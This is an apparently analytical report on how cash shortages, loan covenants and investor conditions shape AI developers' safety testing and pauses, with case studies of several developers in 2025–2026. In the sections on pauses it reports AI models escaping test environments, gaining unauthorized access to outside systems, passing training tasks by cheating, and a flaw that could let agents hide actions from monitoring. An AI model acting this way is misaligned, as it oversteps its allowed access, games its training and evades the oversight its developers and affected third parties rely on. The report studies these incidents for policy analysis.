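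Madsen found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to Brigham Young University, which publicized the study, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. Airlines that fell far short of their profit goals were therefore among the safest, which conflicts with a simple link between low profits and accidents. Rose assumed in her calculations that accidents rise or fall steadily with profits, so she could not have detected such a pattern.

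If these results apply to AI developers, having plenty of cash won't necessarily keep them from cutting back on safety. Managers at a rich, publicly traded developer would still have a reason to shorten a model's tests if launching it two weeks late could mean missing a quarterly profit forecast.

### When owners can leave the bill to others

Workers and passengers can sometimes make a company pay for being unsafe, by demanding higher wages or choosing a competitor. People who live near a toxic waste site usually can't, and neither could the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model.

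Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied pollution from factories that belonged to subsidiaries of larger companies. Under the American Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43m. When a subsidiary was insolvent, some courts used to hold its parent company liable merely for having the power to control it. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting site directly. Courts in some regions had already applied a similarly narrow rule, so factories there served as a comparison group.

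Over the next five years, factories whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic waste on land by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They did not produce noticeably more goods, but they made 15% to 17% fewer production changes meant to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found that these effects came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, and from parents that were close to distress or already had environmental liabilities. Pollution also rose mainly at companies whose executives gained from volatile share prices, as executives with large holdings of stock options usually do.

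The comparison accounts well for bad management, because it is between factories that had the same parent company but were under different courts. However, the ruling changed who would pay for the harm, not how much cash companies had. Akey and Appel suggested that companies near distress stopped spending on pollution control to free up money for urgent needs. These companies may also have responded more strongly just because they were more likely to need the new protection. So this is the strongest evidence that companies neglect outsiders when someone else will bear the cost, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a cash shortage.

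### How far the comparison with AI holds

Accidents are a much better measure of safety for airlines than for AI developers. Crashes are hard to hide, and Rose had almost 1,000 accidents to analyse. Even so, her main estimate was only marginally significant. Suppose a developer releases five models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a cut in safety spending doubles that chance. The probability of no disaster over five years would fall only from 78% to 60%, so the developer would probably still have a clean record after the cut.

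Airlines also have to follow rules set by the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects them, whereas AI developers largely set their own tests. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at large airlines. This is reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also very large companies, if large airlines stayed safe because they could always raise money. But she also suggested that the regulator may have watched large airlines more closely. If so, they were protected by oversight that AI developers lack.

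A distressed developer would also gain much more money from testing faster than from firing its safety staff. If OpenAI employed 500 people on safety and security at $1m each, they would cost $500m a year, about 1% of the cash it expects to burn in 2026. Dismissing all of them would extend its runway by about four days. But if a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue of about $3.3bn a month by 15%, each month of extra testing would postpone about $500m of sales.

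It is less clear that a developer short of money would cut computing for safety research. Like a training run, this research takes chips from paying customers when demand is strong, but it costs little extra when the chips would otherwise be idle. If a fall in demand caused the shortage of money, the developer could still afford this research, unless it wanted the idle chips for one last large training run.

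Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these cuts.

| Safety work | How a developer could cut it | Published figures that might show the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Give testers less time, or run fewer tests | Test results published with a new model, though not usually the hours spent |
| Computing for safety research | Move chips to customers or to training | Total research costs, which needn't separate safety from other work |
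| Security staff | Leave vacancies unfilled | Total number of employees, and serious breaches after they happen |
| Monitoring of how customers use models | Review fewer suspicious accounts | Counts of banned accounts, where a developer publishes them |

Some of these figures could even improve after a cut. A developer that reviews fewer accounts will ban fewer, which might look like a fall in misuse. Airline incident reports have the same weakness, because an airline that stops reporting hazards appears safer.

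The most useful figure would be the number of days testers had with the final version of a model before launch. A developer could inflate its safety budget by relabelling ordinary research, but dates are harder to misreport, particularly if outside testers publish when they received access. One short test period wouldn't prove much, since a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing. It would be much stronger evidence if the periods kept getting shorter while the models became more capable and the developer's cash ran down.

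## What AI companies have done when money or position tightened

AI companies that ran short of money have mostly cut back or been absorbed by richer companies. No known case is clearly a gamble for resurrection, in which a failing developer spends its last reserves on one large training run. Developers with plenty of money have been less consistent. OpenAI has reportedly shortened safety tests, but it has also stopped training for safety reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it then paused parts of its work several times that year.

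### Start-ups that ran short

Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, raised about $100m in 2022 and spent far more than it earned. By late 2023 the press was reporting unpaid cloud bills and a search for a buyer. In December the company began charging for commercial use of its newest models. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and the company laid off about a tenth of its staff the next month. In June new investors put in a reported $80m, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100m of debt.

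The suppliers' concession resembles one of Myers's remedies for debt overhang. Stability kept releasing image models, but it shrank rather than risking everything on one of them. It may have had no choice, since several of the researchers who developed Stable Diffusion left in early 2024.

Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is a better test because it had the means to gamble. It raised $1.3bn in June 2023 and bought access to a very large number of chips, but it earned little revenue. In March 2024, less than two weeks after the company released a new model, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650m, mainly to license its models, and the remaining company turned to selling software to businesses. The founders had good jobs to go to, which weakened any personal motive for one last training run. They may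 also have thought Microsoft could give them far more computing capacity than they could buy themselves.

Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, said in January 2025 that his company would stop training the very largest models. Much of its training team moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI went on to build business software using other companies' models. Another Chinese start-up, Baichuan, narrowed its work to medical AI. Money was only one reason. American export controls made the best chips hard to get, and their rival DeepSeek was releasing free models that were probably better than anything a small company could train, so cutting back might have been sensible even for a company with more cash.

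Builder.ai, a London company that built apps for businesses, didn't train frontier models, but its collapse is relevant because it had so little time to react. In May 2025, after the company sharply lowered its sales figures, a lender seized about $37m from its accounts, and Builder.ai soon began insolvency proceedings. Like the highly distressed firms whose creditors stepped in after hurricanes, it had no money left to take risks with.

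Most of these companies could not have afforded the gamble the theory describes. In late 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and soon perhaps $1bn. It also suggested that the technology giants might end up buying promising start-ups that lacked resources. The fact that small companies did not gamble is therefore weak evidence about what a developer with tens of billions of dollars would do.

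Whether a decision looks like a gamble also depends on how it turned out. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, kept training large models at a loss and raised money by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. If investors had turned them down, the same spending might now look reckless.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In early December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a temporary "code red" and told staff to pause other projects and focus on ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Google's newest model had just outperformed OpenAI's on many measures. ChatGPT still had 910m monthly users against 345m for Google's Gemini, but its consumer subscriptions in large European countries had barely grown since the summer.

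OpenAI was losing ground to a rival, but it had enough money to last about nineteen months at the rate it then expected to burn cash.

Altman reportedly paused work on advertising in ChatGPT as part of the code red, even though adverts would have brought in money fairly soon. A company desperate for cash would more likely have sped that work up. The delay was short, however, and OpenAI began testing adverts in early 2026. It later dropped its video generator, Sora, freeing computing capacity for other products.

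The oil companies Gilje studied did something similar when they moved money from exploration to wells they were surer of. But OpenAI was reallocating a growing budget, so it dropped side projects without cutting back overall.

OpenAI made its largest bet before the code red, when investors were eager. It signed letters of intent for about $1.4tn of computing capacity, roughly 100 times its 2025 revenue. When one of its investors asked on a podcast how it would pay, Altman answered, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." A company that can say this still has a lot to lose, so it is not gambling out of desperation. It may still be taking an enormous risk, though letters of intent are usually much easier to abandon than binding contracts.

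### Less time for safety tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week in 2024 to meet a launch date. OpenAI defended its testing in both cases, and said in 2025 that automation had made it more efficient.

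A shortage of cash is a poor explanation for what the 2025 report described, because OpenAI had agreed its $40bn funding round less than two weeks before the report. Competition is a better explanation, since several rivals were releasing strong models at the time. Money may have mattered indirectly, because investors who pay a high price for shares expect fast growth.

The reports show how little time testers had, but a few people's accounts can't establish whether the shorter tests missed anything dangerous.

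### Pauses during a funding round

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

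OpenAI also accepted some lasting costs. It began monitoring model activity more closely, which it estimated would add 20% to the computing needed for that activity. It said its stricter security rules had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

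OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although it was asking investors for $30bn that same month. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can hold back a model while trying to raise money. The oil companies that rushed their projects before debt negotiations had given reason to expect that OpenAI would hurry out new products to impress investors.

It is much weaker evidence about distress, because OpenAI could afford to wait. The company is expected to burn about $123m a day in 2026, and the two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they had delayed all of OpenAI's work by that long, it would burn about $3bn more before reaching the same point. That is 3% of the $100bn it reportedly holds, not counting any sales lost to rivals. The real cost was probably lower, since customers could still use ChatGPT.

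OpenAI had several other reasons to hold back:

- **Staff.** Some senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
- **Politics.** Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. OpenAI's announcement of the September pause came hours after it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported.
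- **Investors.** Another attack by one of its models could have done more damage to the funding round than a late launch.
- **A recent launch.** OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it already had a new model to sell.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the first pause. It had said in August that it couldn't rule out that the model posed critical cybersecurity risks. The company was therefore holding back some work while going ahead with a launch that mattered a great deal commercially.

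The pauses did not fix everything. In October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

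### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise when it had no trouble raising money. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30bn at a valuation of $380bn. Its annualised revenue was $14bn and had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect twelve days after the announcement, dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause.

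Anthropic's old policy set out levels of capability and the protections a model at each level would need. If Anthropic couldn't put those protections in place in time, it would stop developing and releasing more capable models. The new policy keeps the protections Anthropic already had, but security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation to the whole industry, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic will adopt stronger protections if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

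Suppose a model will reach a new level in June, but the security it needs won't be ready until September. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have been expected to wait three months. Under the new one, it could publish an assessment of the risk and go ahead.

Anthropic's main argument for the change followed the logic of the race models. If it slowed down to add protections and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind and less careful companies would take the lead. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

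Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a new level, because that could trigger expensive protections or a pause. This incentive would be stronger for a company short of money, which could least afford either.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and concluded that being honest about this was better than leaving in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

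Their first worry seems most serious if Anthropic runs short of money. The embarrassment of breaking a public promise might have restrained an executive with six months of cash left. Anthropic gave up this protection when it was easy to keep. Williams and Freund suggested that the company could instead commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. That would be harder to evade than a general promise to be careful, and it would matter most in a year of budget cuts.

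### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic paused quite a lot of work later that year, even though it had dropped the pledge. Most of the details below come from its own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In April the company froze, for about a month, all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures probably cost it some sales, but its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter.

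Rapid growth seems to have caused some of the problems the freeze was meant to fix. Anthropic was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than it could check them. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. So safety checks can weaken at a company that has plenty of money but is in a hurry.

In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged that the reinforcement learning pause was plausibly much more expensive, and noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully paused.

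Anthropic also postponed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that he wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

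Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

Six weeks is a substantial delay for the industry. Amodei pointed out that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

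Anthropic did not make this decision under financial pressure. It had begun trading on the stock market eleven days earlier, after its record share sale. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Many things can move a share price in a day, but shareholders clearly didn't punish the company for the delay.

Caution may also have helped Anthropic commercially. A review published by Fudan University described the company's safety policies as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company had been short of computing capacity in 2026 and could use the freed chips to serve paying customers. There is no evidence that this was the motive.

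Amodei also showed less restraint where acting alone would have hurt Anthropic more. He recommended a law that would stop developers from using a new frontier model for research on more capable AI for at least 60 days after training it. Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days.

People inside OpenAI and Anthropic mostly blame rivalry for the pressure to move fast. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic the same week, accused both companies of racing and "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both companies could still raise billions of dollars when he wrote this.

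### xAI before and after it joined SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models founded by Elon Musk, was reportedly burning about $1bn a month in mid-2025. That July it borrowed $5bn and raised about the same amount by selling shares. It released Grok 4 the same month without publishing a safety report, only days after Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X.

xAI's priorities and its wish to catch up with rivals explain this better than a shortage of money does, because similar problems continued when the company had more. In January 2026, it raised $20bn. That same month, regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for producing sexualized images of real people, including children.

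SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, giving xAI a parent with a large business of its own. Musk controlled both companies, so the deal is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid or demanded. SpaceX's agreement to supply computing capacity to Anthropic brings in steady income, which is almost the opposite of using the chips for one last high-risk project.

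It is unclear whether Grok became safer under SpaceX, and fewer scandals would not be enough to settle the question.

### Restraint has come from companies with money

The table separates companies that were running short of money from those that mainly faced competition or public pressure. Some companies appear more than once because they responded in more than one way.

| Response | Short of money, or unable to keep paying for frontier training | Able to raise money, but under other pressure |
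|---|---|---|
| Gamble on a large training run | No clear case | No clear case |
| Retrenchment | Stability AI, 01.AI, Baichuan | OpenAI's code red and the end of Sora |
| Sale or absorption | Inflection, part of 01.AI's team | xAI |
| Faster commercial release | Stability AI's paid licences, in part | OpenAI's shorter tests and its adverts, xAI's Grok 4 |
| Restraint for safety reasons | No clear case | OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's pauses and delayed training |

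Two cases don't fit any of these responses. Builder.ai lost its cash before it could choose one. Anthropic's policy change in February altered what the company promised but didn't immediately change a model or a release.

There are too few cases to estimate how likely each response is. The companies also differ in size, nationality and the character of their founders, so the effect of money can't be isolated. Stability AI and 01.AI may have retreated because they were small, and a developer with $50bn left might not do the same.

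The two empty cells in the first row are also less reassuring than they look, because outsiders can rarely tell a desperate training run from an ordinary one. Developers don't publish what they expected a run to achieve or what else they could have done with the money. The public learned about Stability's unpaid bills and OpenAI's finances mainly from the press.

The evidence on safety is even more lopsided. Developers announce their pauses, partly because pauses make them look responsible, but they have no reason to announce that they gave testers less time. OpenAI and Anthropic also get far more attention than companies that fail. If Stability cut its safety checks in its worst months, few people outside the company would have noticed.

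No frontier developer is publicly known to have come close to insolvency yet. Every company in the table that paused probably had about two years of cash or could easily raise more. A six-week delay uses very little of such a company's runway, but it would use almost a quarter of the runway of a developer with six months of cash.

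## Contracts with lenders and investors

A developer's loan agreements may require it to get its lenders' permission before spending its last reserves on a training run. Lenders can be good at stopping this kind of gamble. They have much less reason to stop a dangerous release, and may even want one, because an early launch can help the developer repay them.

### How a loan agreement can block a training run

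Suppose a developer owes $12bn, has $20bn in cash and wants to spend $15bn on one training run. A covenant might require it to keep at least $12bn in cash, which leaves $8bn for the run. Limits on new debt and asset sales would prevent it from borrowing the other $7bn or selling chips to raise it.

Many agreements also cap capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment). Such a cap would miss most of the cost of a training run on rented chips, because rent is usually an operating cost. For an AI developer, the minimum cash balance is probably the most useful of these limits.

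Lenders may also take security, a right to seize particular assets if the borrower defaults. The developer then can't easily use the same assets to borrow from someone else. But a lender that seized a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might be less careful with them than the developer.

Another protection is to pay out the loan in stages. If the developer breaks a covenant after receiving $3bn of a promised $12bn, the lender can withhold the remaining $9bn.

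A breach usually also lets the lender demand immediate repayment and seize the collateral, but most lenders prefer to negotiate. In the example, a developer that went ahead with the run would have $5bn left and couldn't repay $12bn, so it would have to accept almost any terms. The lender might waive the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate and a cap on research spending.

By then the developer has spent the money. Lenders typically check covenants once a quarter, using accounts that arrive weeks later. If the developer paid for the run on 1 April, the lenders might not find out until August. They could avoid this delay by requiring the developer to keep the $12bn in an account it can't draw on without their consent.

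A badly chosen limit can also raise false alarms. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567m in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A covenant that required a profit every quarter would have put it in breach in the third quarter, even though it held about $132bn.

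### What companies do after a breach

*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) compared American companies on either side of a covenant limit. Suppose a loan requires a company's short-term assets to be at least 1.5 times its short-term debts. A company at 1.49 is hardly different from one at 1.51, but only the first company's lender has gained the right to intervene. The study found that investment fell sharply after a breach, mainly at companies where lenders had more reason to worry about what managers might do.

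In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) found that 32% of bank loan agreements with listed companies capped capital expenditure. Lenders were more likely to demand a cap as a borrower's credit got worse. Companies with a new cap invested less, and their market value and operating performance then improved. This suggests that much of the investment the lenders prevented wasn't worth making.

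The effect on research is particularly relevant to AI. *Banks' Interventions and Firms' Innovation* (Gu, Mao and Tian, 2017) found that companies produced fewer patents after breaking a covenant, but patent quality didn't fall. The reduction came mostly from projects unrelated to the companies' main business, and the companies' value rose.

These studies are good evidence that lenders can restrain a borrower's investment and that investors often benefit, but they may be less reassuring when the borrower is an AI developer. The developer's largest training run is its main business, so lenders might let it continue and press for cuts to research that looks like a side project. That could easily include safety research that mostly benefits outsiders. The increase in workplace injuries after covenant breaches is another reason to expect cuts to safety.

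### Anthropic's bank loan and convertible notes

Anthropic has a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. In September 2026 a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley raised the limit from about $3bn to $15bn for five years, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The banks have guarantees and security, but will give up both if at least two of the three main rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rate Anthropic investment grade (BBB- or better).

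This makes sense for the banks, since companies with good ratings rarely default. But Anthropic might earn the ratings while it is growing quickly and get into trouble later. The banks would then have less power over it than they have today, while it is healthy, unless the agreement restores the security after a downgrade.

Press coverage of the facility discusses its price and security but mentions no minimum cash balance or spending limit, the terms that could let the banks block a training run. Anthropic's prospectus warns of a possible default, which suggests that its financing agreements contain conditions it could fail to meet, but the warning doesn't show what they are.

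The banks would have limited influence even with strict covenants. The full $15bn would cover only about eleven weeks of the roughly $70bn that Anthropic has to pay over the next year, and a company with plenty of cash can do without it. The interest rate would also give Anthropic little reason for caution. It would be 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if Anthropic had an A rating and 1.25 points above if it had a BBB- rating. On $15bn, the difference is $75m a year, less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

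The Business Times reported that Anthropic also had $6.2bn of convertible notes outstanding to Amazon at the end of June and could issue another $77bn to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, put Broadcom's portion at up to $42bn, which Anthropic would use to lease chips. The article put Anthropic's own debt at zero in June, presumably because it didn't count notes that were likely to become shares.

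Convertible notes reduce the reward for risk shifting, because the noteholders share in any success. Suppose the $12bn of debt in the worked example could convert into half of the company. If the training run succeeded, the company would be worth $30bn and the lenders would convert, leaving the owners with $15bn instead of $18bn. The owners' average payoff from the run would drop from $3.6bn to $3bn. They would still prefer the run to the cautious plan, which would leave them with nothing.

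### Who watches the chip leases

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that separate companies lease chips to Anthropic and use its payments to repay their lenders, and that Broadcom steps in only after a default. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* lists the terms below for the first deal, which was for about $35bn.

| Part of the deal | Amount | Interest at issue | Who mainly loses if Anthropic stops paying |
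|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes sold to banks | About $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Broadcom |
| Senior notes sold to other investors | $24bn | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Junior notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | The noteholders |

Senior noteholders have little reason to monitor Anthropic. Before the deal closed, Semafor's *Liz's view* reported that the part backed by Broadcom would carry an interest rate close to Broadcom's own, so those investors were mostly judging Broadcom's credit.

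Broadcom has more to lose, but it also profits from selling the chips. Suppose a supplier earns $4bn on a $10bn order and guarantees the whole debt. Even with a 30% chance of losing the full $10bn, it would gain $1bn on average. Such a guarantor may let its customer take a risk that an ordinary bank would refuse.

The junior noteholders had trouble getting information. Anthropic resisted giving potential buyers detailed financial information, and some declined to invest, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Others stayed out because they would have had to provide the money in stages, The Paypers reported. Staged funding protects lenders, but it can also put them off because it can lower their returns.

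The rating agency KBRA also had limited information when it rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, in June. 许 reported that KBRA had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but no figures for free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. KBRA used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts, which should help lenders notice when its cash is running down, though not judge its training runs.

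### What the ratings and yields mean

KBRA's rating doesn't count towards releasing the banks' security, because KBRA isn't one of the three agencies named in the agreement. In late November, bond-fund managers expected those agencies to rate Anthropic in the double-B range as well, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals had already traded at yields above 10%.

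These yields don't suggest that investors expect Anthropic to fail soon. The first junior notes paid 2.75 percentage points more than the senior ones. If noteholders expected to recover half their money after a default, the extra yield would compensate them for a default risk of about 5% a year. They probably expected a lower risk, since investors also want to be paid for bearing uncertainty.

A junk rating would hurt Anthropic but might make it easier to stop the company from gambling. The banks would keep their security, and buyers of high-risk bonds usually demand more covenants than buyers of safe ones. The company would also have to raise money in a smaller market. NDTV Profit put the American market for junk bonds at about $1.7tn, compared with $8.6tn for investment-grade corporate bonds.

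The hope of a better rating may itself encourage financial caution. Anthropic's chief executive has said he hopes the company will become investment grade, and spending most of its cash on one uncertain project would make that harder. However, Xu reported that bankers advising Anthropic and OpenAI had lobbied the main agencies for investment-grade ratings. If an agency rated a company too generously, the banks would lose their security too early.

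Lenders will soon have more at stake. The Business Times reported a second leasing deal worth $63bn, in which Broadcom will protect the senior lenders against a fall in the chips' value. An earlier proposal for a $60bn deal included $18bn of junior debt, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026). If the final deal has a similar split, junior lenders will have about four times as much at risk as in the first deal, and they may insist on better information.

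### OpenAI and xAI

Much less is public about OpenAI's loan terms. It obtained a $4bn revolving credit line in October 2024, with an option to add $2bn, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, $4bn would last about a month. Banks lending so little relative to the company's spending are unlikely to have much control over it, whatever the covenants.

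xAI borrowed $5bn in 2025, but it now belongs to SpaceX, which has investment-grade ratings from all three main agencies. SpaceX sold $25bn of bonds in June 2026, and their price fell immediately, The Business Times reported. Bondholders who dislike a company's plans can sell their bonds, which makes its next borrowing more expensive, but they usually can't veto a project. Lenders to SpaceX also judge the finances of the whole group. xAI could lose a lot of money without putting SpaceX in breach of anything, as long as the rest of the business did well.

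### Why lenders would approve a dangerous release

Suppose a developer owes $12bn and is certain to be worth $11bn if it finishes its safety tests. If it releases its model early, it will be worth $12.5bn, but there is a 1% chance that the model causes $500bn of harm to outsiders. The creditors have no collateral, so after a disaster they would share the company's assets with the victims in proportion to what each is owed.

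| Average outcome | Finish the tests | Release early |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors receive | $11bn | About $11.9bn |
| Owners receive | $0 | About $0.5bn |
| Outsiders lose, after compensation | $0 | About $4.9bn |

In 99 cases out of 100, the early release lets the creditors recover their full $12bn instead of $11bn. In the remaining case they receive about $0.3bn. They are still better off on average, so they approve the release even though the expected harm is $5bn.

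They would keep approving it until the chance of disaster reached about 8.5%, at which point the expected harm would exceed $42bn. If they had first claim on the company's assets, they would approve it however likely the disaster was, because they would recover the full $12bn either way.

The same creditors would oppose the early release if the company were healthy. Suppose it would be worth $100bn if it finished the tests and $101.5bn if it released early. The creditors would get their $12bn in full without the early release, so releasing early would gain them nothing and lose them about $0.1bn on average because of the risk of a disaster. Lenders can therefore have a reason to favour caution while a developer is doing well, but lose that reason when the developer gets into trouble.

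### Investor conditions that reward a long shot

Amazon will pay $35bn of its investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported these conditions, citing the Financial Times.

A condition like this can make a bad project attractive. Suppose a developer that meets the condition can sell shares for $35bn, and other investors would pay only half as much for them. Meeting the condition is then worth an extra $17.5bn. A risky training run that raised the chance of meeting it from 10% to 30% would add $3.5bn on average, so the developer might choose that run even if it otherwise expected to lose $3bn on it.

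As long as OpenAI can go public, the AGI condition probably has little effect, because a listing is a much surer way to get the money. The listing condition adds to the pressure to show new revenue beforehand, but a listing also requires audited accounts and public disclosure. If the stock market closed to AI companies, achieving AGI would be the only way left to get the $35bn. The contract would then give OpenAI an incentive to attempt something unlikely to succeed when it found it hardest to raise money elsewhere.

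Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic has a safer kind of condition. A credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and it expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, according to capefearadvisors. Anthropic can't unlock this money by taking a technical gamble, because Amazon controls the deliveries. But the facility will expire around May 2029, so it won't be available if Anthropic runs short of money in 2030 or later, when roughly half of its spending commitments begin, according to NDTV Profit.

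Developers also can't count on every investment that a partner announces. Nvidia originally planned to invest $100bn in OpenAI but invested $30bn instead, iDNES.cz reported. A developer that had already signed computing contracts because it expected such an investment could fall into financial distress if the investor changed its mind.

### Safety promises in loan agreements

A lender could add a safety covenant to a loan. For example, the developer might promise to give outside testers at least thirty days with the final version of each model, and the lender could demand repayment if the developer broke that promise.

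The lender would be responsible for enforcing a covenant that requires the developer to run its tests before release. But in the early-release example, creditors gain about $0.9bn on average if the developer skips the tests, so they would waive the covenant. A better agreement would require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the release, such as an independent trustee who can go to court to block it.

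Lenders might accept such a clause if the developer asked for it while it was healthy. If they thought there was a 5% chance that the developer would one day be in the position described in the example, giving up the right to waive the covenant would cost them about $44m on average, less than 0.4% of a $12bn loan. Once the developer was in trouble, they would want $0.9bn for the same concession.

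Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on environmental or social targets. The rate usually changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is so little that an AI developer under pressure would simply pay the penalty. On $15bn of borrowing, a penalty of 0.05 percentage points comes to $7.5m a year, or about an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

The covenant would also have to define safety without relying on a policy that the developer can change. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI greatly speeding up progress. If a covenant referred to whatever version of the policy was in force, Anthropic could avoid a breach by rewriting the threshold. A fixed version would be harder to evade, but it might soon be out of date. Requiring a minimum number of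 testing days would avoid much of this problem.

### Putting safety money out of reach

Williams and Freund's suggestion of a minimum level of staff or investment would be stronger if the developer set the money aside in advance. It could put $1bn into a trust that pays only for safety work. That would employ 500 people for two years at $1m each a year, and it equals about eight days of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026.

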